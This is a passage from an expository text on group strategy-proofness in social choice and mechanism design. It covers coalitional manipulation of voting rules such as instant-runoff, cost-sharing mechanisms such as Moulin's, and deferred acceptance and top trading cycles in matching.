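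In the 2026 paper, Durand calculates critical values for nearly all standard rules that use rankings. The *maximin* rule elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best. A coalition for candidate 2 can rank some third candidate above candidate 1, but it cannot change the votes of those who honestly prefer 1 to both, whose share is θ + (1 − θ)/3. Candidate 2's result against candidate 1 is at most (1 − θ)/2. These two shares are equal at θ = 1/7, which is the critical value for any number of candidates. For the Borda count the critical value is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 0.4 with four candidates, twice plurality's. Veto has a critical value of 1, so no concentration of opinion short of unanimity protects it.

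The model predicts quite well which rules are more vulnerable, even though real voters don't choose between one favoured ranking and pure chance. Durand tested it on ballots from 162 American elections, collected by FairVote, and on 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users. With five candidates, the order of the critical values closely matched the order of the manipulation rates in both collections. The main exceptions were Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules. The rates were much lower in the elections than in the film ratings, so the critical values are useful for ranking rules but not for predicting how often manipulation is possible.

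### The Super Condorcet Winner

The argument for instant-runoff voting requires only that one candidate have an above-average share of first places in every set of candidates that includes them. Durand calls such a candidate a *Super Condorcet Winner*. For sets of two, this means beating each rival in a pairwise vote, so a Super Condorcet Winner is also an ordinary *Condorcet winner*. If a Super Condorcet Winner exists, instant-runoff voting elects that candidate and no coalition can profitably change the result.

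In an example from Durand's 2026 paper, eleven voters have these rankings:

- Five rank B first, then A, then C.
- Four rank A first, then C, then B.
- Two rank C first, then A, then B.

A has four of the 11 first places, which is more than a third. A also beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, so A is a Super Condorcet Winner. Under plurality, B wins with five votes, but C's two supporters can elect A by voting for A instead. Under instant-runoff voting, C drops out and A wins. B's five supporters would like to eliminate A before the final round, but B and C would each need at least four first places, and only seven are available because A's four supporters will still rank A first.

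Durand found a Super Condorcet Winner in 94.05% of the Netflix profiles and 96.20% of the FairVote profiles. Instant-runoff voting resisted every coalition in 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles, so a Super Condorcet Winner was present in 98% and more than 99% of the resistant profiles, respectively. Such winners are common because a candidate needs only a slight advantage to be above average in every subset of candidates.

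These percentages come from 11,215 and 10,044 profiles, which Durand generated by adding small random variations to the original ratings and ballots. The FairVote profiles come from only 162 elections. Many voters in those elections ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest of their rankings at random.

Instant-runoff voting becomes vulnerable to a coalition when the candidate who would beat every rival in a pairwise vote has too few first places to avoid elimination. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates, and Left gets 40 first places, Centre 25 and Right 35. All supporters of Left and Right rank Centre second, and 17 of Centre's supporters prefer Left to Right. If everyone votes honestly, Centre drops out and Left beats Right by 57 to 43. But if six of Right's supporters put Centre first, Centre has 31 first places and Right has 29. Right then drops out and Centre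 beats Left by 60 to 40, a result the six prefer to a victory for Left.

Such situations are common in a completely even race, which is modelled by Impartial Culture (θ = 0). *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) proves that under this model, instant-runoff voting in large electorates is almost always manipulable when there is no Super Condorcet Winner. Its manipulation rate tends to about 17% with three candidates, 35% with four, 50% with five and 96% with fourteen. The two-round system's rate tends to 100% with four or more. Instant-runoff voting's resistance to coalitions therefore depends on one candidate having at least a slight advantage, especially when there are many candidates. In the Netflix data, its manipulation rate stayed below 12% for every number of candidates, up to eleven.

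### What the coalition would have to do

Coalitions may rarely form even when the manipulation rate is high. Take a plurality election with a million voters, four candidates and θ = 0.1. Candidate 1 gets about 325,000 votes and candidate 2 about 225,000. Another 225,000 voters support candidate 3 or 4 but prefer 2 to 1, and more than 100,000 of them would have to switch to 2 for 2 to win. In an even race, a coalition only slightly larger than √n can be enough, even under instant-runoff voting.

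De Panafieu and colleagues therefore treat the rate mainly as a measure of regret: how often honest voters would learn after the count that they could have got a better result by voting differently together. To organise the switch beforehand, they would need good information about the other votes, which Procaccia and Rosenschein assume the conspirators have. Without it, a group would be limited to lies like the obvious group manipulations discussed earlier.

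A coalition may also find it difficult to work out which ballots to cast. Deciding whether a coalition can manipulate an instant-runoff election is *NP-complete*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. De Panafieu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this difficulty seemed to discourage strategic voting. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Procaccia and Rosenschein found that in large elections under scoring rules, the coalition's size and the candidates' expected scores usually settle whether it can succeed. Mossel and colleagues conclude that complexity is a poor defence against manipulation, partly because the hardest computational problems tend to occur at sudden transitions, whereas a coalition's power grows smoothly.

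Other voters may also respond, which the manipulation rate ignores. In the election between Left, Centre and Right, suppose Left's supporters learn that six of Right's supporters plan to put Centre first and Right second. If three of Left's supporters then vote for Right, the first places are 37 for Left, 32 for Right and 31 for Centre. Centre drops out after all, and Left wins by 54 to 46. Right's supporters can prevent this if ten of them, instead of six, put Centre first. Centre then has 35 first places, and the remaining 65 are too few to put both Left and Right ahead of it.

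## How can a cost be shared so that no group gains by lying?

Unlike an election, which only has to choose a winner, a cost-sharing mechanism has to decide who receives a service and what each of them pays, and the payments should cover the cost.

Let C(S) be the known cost of serving a set S of people. Each person i has a private value vᵢ for the service and reports a bid bᵢ. Anyone who gets the service has a payoff of their value minus the price they pay, and everyone else has a payoff of zero. The rules throughout are that people without the service pay nothing, nobody pays more than their bid, and nobody receives money.

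Mia, Nils and Olga live on a remote lane and want broadband. The cable costs 12 no matter how many of them connect, and the provider can leave out anyone who doesn't pay. The connection is worth 7 to Mia, 5 to Nils and 3 to Olga. These values total 15, so connecting all three would create a surplus of 3.

### Offering shares until nobody refuses

Hervé Moulin proposed the standard mechanism for this problem in 1999. It needs a list of *cost shares*, where ξ(i, S) is the amount person i pays if the mechanism serves exactly the set S.

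1. Collect the bids and let S be everyone.
2. Offer each person i in S the share ξ(i, S).
3. If every bid in S is at least as high as the share, serve S, charge the shares and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove someone whose bid is below their share and return to step 2.

With equal shares, each of the three neighbours is first asked to pay 4. Olga refuses, which raises the share to 6, and then Nils refuses. Mia would now have to pay the whole 12, so she refuses too. Nobody gets broadband, and the surplus of 3 is lost.

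The shares are *cross-monotonic*, meaning that nobody's share rises when more people are served: ξ(i, S) ≥ ξ(i, T) whenever i belongs to S and S is a subset of T. Moulin proved that his mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof whenever the shares have this property, so no group can manipulate it.

A set is affordable if everyone in it bids at least their share in that set. The mechanism serves every member of any affordable set T. While all of T remains, each member's share is no higher than their share in T, so they all accept and none can be the first to leave.

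Suppose that honest bids lead to the set S, that a joint lie leads to the set S′, and that no member of the lying group loses. Everyone in S′ then pays at most their true value. Outsiders bid honestly and accepted their shares, and a member who paid more than their value would have lost by lying, since honesty never gives anyone less than zero. So S′ is affordable at the true values, and S therefore contains S′. By cross-monotonicity, everyone in S′ pays at least as much as they would in S. People outside S′ get zero. The lie therefore benefits nobody inside or outside the group.

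The second-price auction fails this stronger test because Ben can lower Ann's price by bidding less. Under Moulin's mechanism, withdrawing can only raise other people's shares, so a person can lower those shares only by staying in at a price above their own value. For instance, if Olga bid 4, all three would connect, and Mia would gain 3 and Nils would gain 1. But Olga would pay 4 for a connection worth 3 to her, so she would agree only in return for a side payment.

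### Why the efficient mechanism runs a deficit

The VCG mechanism would connect all three neighbours, because their values add up to more than the cost. It charges each person the loss they cause the others, including the provider. Without Mia, the other two values add up to 8, so the provider would not lay the cable and nobody would gain or lose anything. With her, Nils and Olga get 8 and the provider spends 12, a net loss of 4, so she pays 4. By the same calculation, Nils pays 12 − 10 = 2 and Olga pays 12 − 12 = 0. The provider collects 6 of the 12 it spends, which leaves a deficit of 6.

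Joint lies make this worse, as in Dora and Emil's building project. If Mia and Nils both report 9, then for each of the three neighbours, the other two reports add up to at least 12. So nobody is pivotal or pays anything, and the provider bears the whole cost.

A different payment rule could not remove the deficit. Georgiou and Swamy's *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design* restates the standard result that, under the ground rules, a strategy-proof mechanism must charge each person it serves the lowest bid that would still have got them the service. An efficient mechanism lays the cable when the bids total at least 12, so these lowest bids are 4, 2 and 0. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, and separately Roberts, showed in the 1970s that no mechanism can in general be strategy-proof, efficient and budget-balanced at once, even if people never collude.

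### Submodular costs and the Shapley value

Moulin's mechanism needs cross-monotonic shares that cover the cost. They always exist if the cost function is *submodular*, meaning that the extra cost of serving one more person never rises as the set already served grows:

C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T) ≤ C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) whenever S is part of T and i is not in T.

The *Shapley value* is one way to find such shares. Suppose the people in S arrive one at a time and each pays the amount their arrival adds to the cost. A person's Shapley share is their average payment over all possible orders of arrival. In a cable network shaped like a tree, the Shapley value splits the cost of each stretch equally among the people whose connection uses it. If there is only a single fixed cost, everyone in S pays an equal share.

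Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, characterised the mechanisms that are both exactly budget-balanced and group strategy-proof when costs are submodular. According to *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, these are all Moulin mechanisms. The designer therefore chooses only which cross-monotonic shares to use.

That choice affects how much surplus can be lost. Suppose Mia must pay the full 12 if she connects, Nils pays it if she doesn't, and Olga pays only if she is alone. These shares are cross-monotonic and cover the cost exactly. But if each neighbour values broadband at just under 12, all three refuse in turn, which loses a surplus of almost 36 − 12 = 24. With equal shares, the largest possible loss is almost 22 − 12 = 10, which occurs when the values are just below 12, 6 and 4. Moulin and Shenker proved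 that for every submodular cost function, the Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case loss.

### How much surplus can be lost?

Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that, even for very simple costs, no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a fixed percentage of the achievable surplus if it must cover its cost and collect at most a fixed multiple of it. Every such mechanism sometimes serves nobody when a positive surplus is available. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, therefore compare the lost surplus with the cost of the efficient outcome.

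Their bound depends on a number α. When the members of a set S join one at a time, each person has some share at the moment they join. The shares are *α-summable* if, for every set S and every order of joining, these amounts add up to at most α × C(S). For the broadband cable, the first neighbour to join has a share of 12, the second 6 and the third 4. The total of 22 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 times the cost, so α is about 1.83.

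If the shares cover the cost and S* is the efficient set, Moulin's mechanism loses at most

(α − 1) × C(S*).

The case in which the mechanism removes everyone shows why. When a member of S* drops out, their value is below the share they were offered. By cross-monotonicity, that offer is no higher than their share would be among only the members of S* still present. The sum of these shares is the same as if the members joined one by one in reverse order, so it is at most α × C(S*). The members' total value is therefore below α × C(S*), and subtracting the cost gives the bound. When all shares are positive, the bound is also tight, because each member's value can be just below the corresponding share.

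For Shapley shares and submodular costs, α is at most Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the number of people in the efficient set. Hₖ grows roughly like the natural logarithm of k and is about 7.5 for 1,000 people. A fixed cost is the worst case. If the cost of serving k people grows like √k, the loss in a large population is at most about equal to the cost.

Dobzinski and colleagues proved that strategy-proof mechanisms that approximately balance the budget cannot avoid a logarithmic loss, even if they only have to stop individuals, not groups, from gaining by lying.

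A subsidy can reduce the loss. If the town paid 3 towards the cable, equal shares would start at 3 instead of 4. All three neighbours would accept, the provider would collect 9 from them, and the mechanism would still be strongly group strategy-proof. But if each neighbour valued broadband at only 3, the town and the neighbours would still spend a total of 12 on a service worth 9.

Roughgarden and Sundararajan balance the two risks using the *social cost*, which is the cost of the service plus the total value of the people left without it. With Shapley shares that cover the full cost, the social cost for n people is at most Hₙ times the minimum. Dividing all the shares by √Hₙ lowers this factor to 2√Hₙ − 1. For 1,000 people, the factor falls from about 7.5 to 4.5, but the mechanism is guaranteed to recover only about 37% of the cost instead of all of it. Larger subsidies cannot improve much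 on this, because no Moulin mechanism can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the square root of log n, however little of the cost it recovers.

### Costs that resist fair division

Many costs are not submodular, and cross-monotonic shares may be unable to cover them. In an example from the lecture notes *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Immorlica and Sabharwal, 2005), serving any one or two of three people costs 1, and serving all three costs 2. Any two people pay at most 1 in total when served as a pair, so by cross-monotonicity they pay at most 1 in total when all three are served. Adding this up over the three pairs counts each person twice, so the three together pay at most 1.5, or 75% of the cost.

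Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed this idea into a general method. For *facility location*, where a provider opens depots and connects each customer to one of them, they proved that no cross-monotonic shares can guarantee recovering more than a third of the cost. A scheme by Pál and Tardos recovers a third, so the limit can't be lowered.

The proof in Immorlica and Sabharwal's notes uses a large artificial region. Suppose it has 100 groups of 10,000 towns each. For every way of picking one town from each group, there is a possible depot at distance 1 from the towns picked and 3 from all others. Opening a depot costs 3, and connecting a town costs its distance from the depot.

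Suppose the mechanism serves every town in one group and one town from each of the other 99. Each depot is close to only one town in the fully served group, so each of that group's other 9,999 towns adds 3 to the cost. The total is 30,100.

Now take one town from the entire group, together with the 99 single towns. One depot can serve these 100 towns for 103, an average of 1.03 each. By cross-monotonicity, the town's share in the larger set is no higher than in this smaller one. Averaged over all ways of choosing the entire group and the single towns, the 10,000 towns therefore pay at most 10,300. The other 99 pay at most 102, the cost of serving them alone. At least one choice must recover no more than this average, which is about 35% of the cost. Increasing the number of groups, and the size of each group even faster, brings the figure down toward a third.

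This region has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible depots, so although the theorem limits what a designer can guarantee in all regions, real networks may allow much more.

The limit is more severe for *vertex cover*. Each user is like a road that needs a traffic camera at one of its ends, and one camera covers every road that meets there. Immorlica and colleagues showed that with n users, cross-monotonic shares can guarantee to recover only a fraction of the cost of order n^(−1/3). This is on the order of a tenth for a thousand users and a hundredth for a million.

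Sharing a cost is harder when the mechanism must resist groups of liars as well as single ones. Georgiou and Swamy show that if only single liars matter, a strategy-proof mechanism can recover the full cost while keeping the social cost within a factor of order log n of the minimum, for any cost that never falls when more people are served. Their method first runs the VCG mechanism to select a set of people. It then offers equal shares of the cost to this set, removes those who refuse, as Moulin's mechanism does, and charges each person who remains the lowest bid that would have kept them in.

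### Making offers one at a time

Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms*, found a compromise that gives up only protection against people who lie to help others while neither gaining nor losing themselves. Their *acyclic mechanisms* make offers in a set order instead of all at once. When somebody refuses, that person leaves and a new round begins, so people later in the order never learn what they would have been offered in the round that ended.

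An example from their paper shows why this helps. Roads A, B and C run in a row. A camera where A meets B costs 4, one where B meets C costs 6, and one at either outer end costs 8. The roads' shares rise together from zero until the shares of the roads meeting at some junction cover the cost of its camera. Those shares then stop rising, and the others continue.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total | Cost |
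|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three roads | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Only B and C | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

C's share falls from 4 to 3 when A leaves, so the shares are not cross-monotonic. Suppose A values a camera at 1, C values it at 3.5, and the mechanism makes all three offers at once. An honest C would refuse 4 and might have to leave, but if C pretended to accept 4, it would stay and pay 3 after A left. If A receives its offer before C, A's refusal ends the round and C is never asked to pay 4.

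In general, the order must ensure that a person's share does not change when people later in the order leave, and does not fall when people at the same place leave as well. If someone earlier leaves, the share may rise or fall. But by the time a person receives an offer, everyone earlier has accepted, and those people stay because later departures do not change their shares. The offers to any one person therefore never fall.

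This is enough for weak group strategy-proofness. Suppose a joint lie makes every member of a group strictly better off, so they all receive the service when they lie. If they would also all receive it when honest, they accept every offer in both cases, and the outcome is the same. Otherwise, at least one member leaves when the group is honest, and the first to leave does so because an offer exceeds their value. The two cases are identical until then, so this member receives the same offer when the group lies. Later offers are no lower, so the member pays more than the service is worth to them, which contradicts the assumption that everyone gains.

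Someone who gains nothing from a lie can still lie to help others. Suppose A values a camera at exactly 2, and B and C each value it at 5. If all three bid honestly, A's payoff is zero and C pays 4, for a payoff of 1. If A bids zero instead, A's payoff is still zero, but C pays 3 and C's payoff rises to 2. Mehta and colleagues note that such a helper always has to give up the service, so this kind of help disappears if people prefer to have the service when its price equals what it is worth to them.

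The table compares the share of the cost that each of the two kinds of mechanism can guarantee with n users. In *set cover*, the provider buys packages that each serve certain users, and in *Steiner tree* problems, it connects users to a source through a network.

| Problem | Best possible for Moulin mechanisms | Acyclic mechanisms of Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | at most order n^(−1/3) | 1/2 |
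| Set cover | at most order n^(−1/2) | order 1/log n |
| Facility location | 1/3 | 62% |
| Steiner tree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer, 2022) extends the approach to several services at once. Its mechanism also removes people step by step, and requires only that the shares a person actually sees never fall during this process. Suppose that a person's value depends only on how many services they receive, and that each further service adds no more value than the one before. Suppose also that costs depend only on how many people are served, and that each further person adds no more cost than the one before. The mechanism is then weakly group strategy-proof, covers the cost exactly and keeps the social cost within a factor of Hₙ of the minimum.

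Indifferent helpers also matter in problems without payments. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) studies where to build a facility on a line to keep the longest distance to any user short. One known rule chooses the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the point halfway between them with probability 1/2. On average, the longest distance is 1.5 times the minimum. The rule is weakly but not strongly group strategy-proof. If three people live at 0, 1 and 2 and all report 1, the facility is certain to go to 1. The person at 1 gains, and the other two still have an average distance of 1. The paper proves that no strongly group strategy-proof rule that relies on reports alone can guarantee a factor below 2, even if it is randomized.

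### Every mechanism that resists indifferent helpers

The limits found by Immorlica and colleagues apply to cross-monotonic shares. When costs are not submodular, other shares can also give strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms, and these might recover more of the cost. In *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, Pountourakis and Vidali identify exactly which shares give such mechanisms for any cost function. Their one added assumption is that anyone can secure the service by bidding high enough.

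Their condition, *fence monotonicity*, considers what happens when some people are certain to receive the service and others cannot. Let L be a set of people who must be served and U a larger set of those who may be. Let ξ*(i, L, U) be the lowest share that i pays in any set that contains i and all of L and lies within U. For every such pair L and U, three things must hold:

- Some set between L and U gives all its members their lowest shares at once.
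- For each person i in U but not in L, some set between L and U includes i and gives all its members outside L their lowest shares.
- If a set D within U gives one of its members less than that person's lowest share, D must leave out some people in L. At least one group of these people could then join D and pay their own lowest shares.

Cross-monotonic shares satisfy the conditions because everyone in U pays least when all of U is served. The first two conditions hold with U itself, and the situation described in the third never arises.

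An example from the paper shows why the first condition is necessary. Persons 1 and 2 bid high enough to be certain of the service, while persons 3 and 4 value it at exactly 30, the only price they could face. Person 1 pays 20 if the mechanism serves 1, 2 and 3, and person 2 pays 20 if it serves 1, 2 and 4. Otherwise, when both are served, each pays 30, so at least one of them must pay 30. If person 1 pays 30, person 4 can withdraw while person 3 bids high, which lowers person 1's price to 20 without making 3 or 4 worse off. If person 2 pays 30, person 3 can withdraw while person 4 bids high, with the same effect on person 2's price.

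The third condition stops a group from gaining by keeping others out. If D is cheaper for someone only because it excludes people who want the service, some of those people can afford to come back in.

To run such a mechanism, the designer has to find the set L of people who strictly gain from the service and the set U, which also includes those who are exactly indifferent. The mechanism then serves a set between L and U that gives everyone in it their lowest share. Pountourakis and Vidali prove that every list of bids has exactly one suitable pair L and U, but they know of no fast general method for finding it. With cross-monotonic shares, Moulin's mechanism finds it quickly.

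The characterisation also shows that abandoning cross-monotonicity does not always help. For any number x ≥ 1, Pountourakis and Vidali give costs for three people under which no strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more than a fraction 1/x. With x = 10, the costs are:

| People served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Any one person | 10 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 110 |
| All three | 1,110 |

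The proof needs two consequences of fence monotonicity. First, one person's presence can't lower a second person's share while raising a third's. Second, if i's presence changes j's share, j's presence doesn't raise i's share.

Suppose that the shares always recover more than a tenth of the cost and never more than all of it. Person 2 pays at most 1 when served with person 1, and so does person 3. If both paid more than 1 when all three are served, each would raise the other's share, which the second rule forbids. So at least one of them, say person 2, pays at most 1 in the full set. There are two cases for the pair of 2 and 3:

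1. Person 2 pays at most 1 in this pair. Alone, person 2 must pay more than 1, so person 3's presence lowers person 2's share. By the second rule, person 3 then pays no more in the pair than alone, which is at most 10. The pair pays at most 11, only a tenth of 110.
2. Person 2 pays more than 1 in this pair. Person 1's presence then lowers person 2's share, so by the first rule it does not raise person 3's, which is below 109 in the pair. By the second rule, person 1 pays no more in the full set than in the pair with person 3, which is at most 1. All three together pay less than 1 + 1 + 109 = 111, a tenth of 1,110.

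Both cases contradict the assumption. The costs in this example are strange, however, because serving persons 1 and 2 together costs less than serving either alone. Most work on cost sharing assumes that an extra customer never reduces the total cost, and the example does not show how badly group strategy-proof mechanisms must do when costs behave that way. Pountourakis and Vidali leave open whether their conditions can produce better mechanisms, or stricter limits, for particular problems.

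## Can matching and the assignment of objects resist groups?

Schools, housing offices and organ exchanges usually assign places, homes and kidneys without charging for them, so the designer cannot use prices to deter lies and must rely on the participants' rankings. The two main algorithms are *deferred acceptance*, which matches two sides that rank each other, and *top trading cycles*, which exchanges objects among their owners. Under deferred acceptance, no group of proposers can lie so that all of them gain. Under top trading cycles with strict rankings, no group can lie so that some members gain and none loses.

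### Deferred acceptance

Paul, Quinn and Rosa each need a thesis supervisor, and Sara, Tom and Uma can each take one student.

- Paul ranks Tom first, then Sara, then Uma.
- Quinn and Rosa rank Sara first, then Tom, then Uma.
- Sara ranks Paul first, then Quinn, then Rosa.
- Tom ranks Rosa first, then Paul, then Quinn.
- Uma would take anyone.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962. Each student asks their favourite supervisor. Each supervisor provisionally keeps the best acceptable applicant and rejects the others, who then ask their next choice. A supervisor may drop a student if a better one asks later. The process stops when no rejected student has anyone left to ask.

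| Round | New requests | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul asks Tom, Quinn and Rosa ask Sara | Rosa |
| 2 | Rosa asks Tom | Paul |
| 3 | Paul asks Sara | Quinn |
| 4 | Quinn asks Tom | Quinn |
| 5 | Quinn asks Uma | nobody |

Paul ends up with Sara, Quinn with Uma and Rosa with Tom. This matching is *stable*, which means that nobody would rather be alone and no student and supervisor would both prefer each other to their partners. Deferred acceptance always finds the stable matching that every proposer likes best.

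Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no group of proposers can lie so that every member strictly gains. Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, derives this from the *blocking lemma*. Let M be a matching in which nobody would rather be alone, and let G be the students who prefer M to the result of honest reports. By the lemma, if G is not empty, some student outside G and some supervisor matched in M to a member of G prefer each other to their partners in M.

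To see why, note that in the honest run each member of G asked the supervisor they have in M, who turned them down for someone better. There are two cases:

1. One of these supervisors ends the honest run with a student outside G. The supervisor prefers this student to their partner in M. The student does not gain from M and has somebody else there, so the student prefers the supervisor too.
2. The members of G merely exchange supervisors among themselves. Take the last request that any of them makes in the honest run. The supervisor who receives it has already rejected their partner in M, since that student still had to ask somebody else. The supervisor is therefore holding another student and now drops them. This student is not in G, because a member of G would have had to make a later request. The student and the supervisor prefer each other to their partners in M.

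Suppose a group of students lies and every member gains under the resulting matching M. By the lemma, some student who does not gain and some supervisor prefer each other to their assignments in M. The student is honest because every liar gains, and the supervisor is honest because only students lie. They therefore report this preference truthfully, which makes M unstable under the reported preferences, so deferred acceptance could not have produced it.

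### Quinn's free favour

Suppose Quinn asks Uma first. Tom then keeps Paul, Sara keeps Rosa, and the process ends after one round. Paul and Rosa get their first choices, and Quinn still gets Uma. Deferred acceptance is therefore not strongly group strategy-proof, even for the proposers.

The proof above does not cover this lie because Quinn takes part without gaining. Quinn and Sara still prefer each other to Uma and Rosa, but Quinn's false report hides this.

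When everyone reported honestly, Quinn's request to Sara displaced Rosa, who displaced Paul, who displaced Quinn. Quinn gained nothing from the request, but Rosa and Paul lost their first choices because of it. This is bossiness, since Quinn can change the others' partners without changing his own.

Quinn may also have a selfish reason to lie. His false report leaves Sara with Rosa, whom she ranks below him. If he and Sara can then make their own arrangement, he gets his first choice. *Robust stability in matching markets* (Kojima 2011) studies students who misreport and then make such a deal with a school. A stable and strategy-proof rule can prevent this only if the schools' priorities are *acyclic*, a condition due to Haluk Ergin. The supervisors' rankings are not acyclic, because Sara puts Paul above Quinn and Quinn above Rosa, while Tom puts Rosa above Paul. With acyclic priorities,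 deferred acceptance is efficient, non-bossy and strongly group strategy-proof for students.

Kojima (2010) proved in *Impossibility of stable and nonbossy matching mechanisms* that no rule is both stable and non-bossy when both sides submit rankings, so a different stable rule would not remove the bossiness. According to *Compatibility between Stability and Strategy-Proofness* (2023), the theorem allows people to hold any ranking and to prefer staying unmatched.

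A variation on the example shows why. Suppose Paul ranks Uma above Sara, and Quinn and Uma accept only each other. Two matchings are now stable. In one, Paul and Rosa get their favourites, Tom and Sara. In the other, Sara and Tom get theirs, Paul and Rosa. A stable rule must choose one of them:

- If it favours the students, let Quinn report Sara first and Uma second. Sara prefers Quinn to Rosa, so the matching is no longer stable. The only stable matching is now the one that favours Sara and Tom, and Quinn still gets Uma.
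- If it favours the supervisors, let Uma report Paul first and Quinn second. Paul prefers Uma to Sara, so only the matching that favours the students is stable, and Uma still gets Quinn.

Either way, somebody changes other people's partners while keeping their own.

*Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) notes that *institution-proposing* deferred acceptance, in which the schools make the offers, is non-bossy when only students report and the schools' priorities are fixed. But under this rule a student can sometimes gain by lying alone, because student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students.

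The bossiness of that rule has limits. *Local non-bossiness* (Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez, 2024) proves that a student cannot change who else attends their school without changing schools. It follows that no group of students assigned to the same school can lie so that one gains and none loses. Students who care first about their school and then about their schoolmates also have no reason to lie individually. Quinn's favour was possible because neither Paul nor Rosa had the same supervisor as him.

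### When the receivers can lie too

The Dubins-Freedman theorem rules out manipulation only by the side that makes the offers. In the variation with two stable matchings, Sara could gain under student-proposing deferred acceptance by reporting that only Paul is acceptable. Rosa would then have to ask Tom, who would drop Paul for her, and Paul would end up with Sara. If the rule favoured the supervisors instead, Paul could gain by reporting that only Tom is acceptable. Alvin Roth showed in 1982 that, when people may hold any ranking, no stable rule is strategy-proof for both sides.

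Mandal allows both proposers and receivers to misreport their preferences and asks which groups can manipulate deferred acceptance so that every member strictly gains. In one-to-one markets, these groups consist entirely of receivers. Their misreports never hurt other receivers or help proposers. The same people also stay unmatched, so nobody without a partner can gain by joining such a group.

Individual and group strategy-proofness can coincide if the possible preferences are suitably restricted. When one side of the market satisfies Mandal's condition, *unrestricted top pairs*, a stable rule is strategy-proof for everyone if and only if it is weakly group strategy-proof for everyone. Under this condition, each member of that side must be able to rank any two possible partners first and second in either order, to accept only one partner, and to prefer staying alone.

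Part of the proof shows that only deferred acceptance with that side proposing can be stable and strategy-proof. Suppose another stable rule gave a proposer a worse partner than deferred acceptance does. The proposer could report that only their partner from deferred acceptance is acceptable. The deferred acceptance matching would still be stable, and since all stable matchings leave the same people unmatched, the rule would have to give the proposer that partner.

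The equivalence does not guarantee that such a rule exists. If both sides have this much freedom, no stable rule is strategy-proof, so the theorem applies to none of them. Restricting receivers' preferences to satisfy *top dominance* makes deferred acceptance safe from manipulation. Under this condition, all of a receiver's possible rankings that place x above two acceptable partners y and z must list y and z in the same order. A receiver typically manipulates by rejecting one applicant for a worse one, hoping that the rejected applicant will displace someone better. Top dominance rules out the false rankings this would require.

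The equivalence fails when colleges admit several students. In Mandal's counterexample, College 1 has two places and Colleges 2 and 3 have one each. Student 5 wants only College 2. College 1's true ranking is students 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it can lie only by moving student 4 to the top. The other colleges' rankings are fixed. The table comes from running student-proposing deferred acceptance when student 5 claims to prefer College 3, when College 1 lies, and when both do.

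| Who lies | College 1 admits | Student 5 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 and 3 | no place |
| Student 5 | 1 and 2 | College 3, which is unacceptable |
| College 1 | 2 and 4 | College 2 |
| Both | 1 and 4 | College 2 |

College 1 prefers students 1 and 4 to students 2 and 3, so both liars gain. If only one of them lies, the liar is worse off and the other is better off. Student 5's detour to College 3 sends student 1 to College 1, and College 1's lie keeps student 4 out of the place student 5 wants. Mandal shows that the rule is strategy-proof in this setting, so only groups can manipulate it. The deal is fragile because once student 5 has lied, College 1 would do even better by ranking honestly.

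### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced the standard model of house exchange in 1974 and credited Gale with the algorithm. In their model, each person owns one house and strictly ranks all the houses.

1. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, who may be themselves.
2. Since everyone points to someone, the arrows form at least one closed cycle. Each person in a cycle gets the house they point to and leaves with it.
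3. The others repeat the process until nobody is left.

No group can lie under this rule so that one member gains and none loses. To prove this, suppose a group lies and no member loses, and take a first-round cycle from the run in which everyone reports truthfully. Everyone in that cycle gets their favourite house, so any liar among them must get the same house when the group lies.

In the run with the lies, the first member of this cycle to leave gets the next member's house, because a liar must get it to avoid a loss and an honest member points to it for as long as it is there. The next member therefore leaves in the same trade, and so does each member after that, so the cycle trades exactly as it did when everyone was honest.

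Members of a second-round cycle could do better only with houses that belonged to first-round people, who still trade those houses among themselves. So no liar in the second round can gain, and by the same argument this cycle also trades as before. Repeating the argument for each later round shows that the lie does not change the assignment.

Bird gave the first proofs in 1984. *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2024) gives a counterexample to a critical claim in those proofs, along with corrected versions.

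The algorithm can also assign places that nobody owns by giving control of each place to the person with the highest priority for it. In the thesis example, Paul would control Sara's place and Rosa would control Tom's. They would trade, and Quinn would get Uma, which is the same matching that Quinn's favour produced but without the need for a favour.

### Owners, brokers and local dictators

Szilvia Pápai generalised top trading cycles in 2000 with *hierarchical exchange rules*. Such a rule divides control of all the objects among the participants, some of whom may control several and others none. Participants then trade in cycles. Someone who leaves with one object gives up control of any others, which pass to those who remain. The rule sets out in advance how objects are inherited, and the inheritance may depend on who has already left and which objects they took.

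If everyone starts with one object, the rule is ordinary top trading cycles. If one person controls all the objects at first and a second person inherits whatever is left, the rule is *serial dictatorship*, under which people choose in a fixed order. Pápai proved that her rules are the only ones that are efficient, strongly group strategy-proof and safe against certain pairs who misreport and then swap objects.

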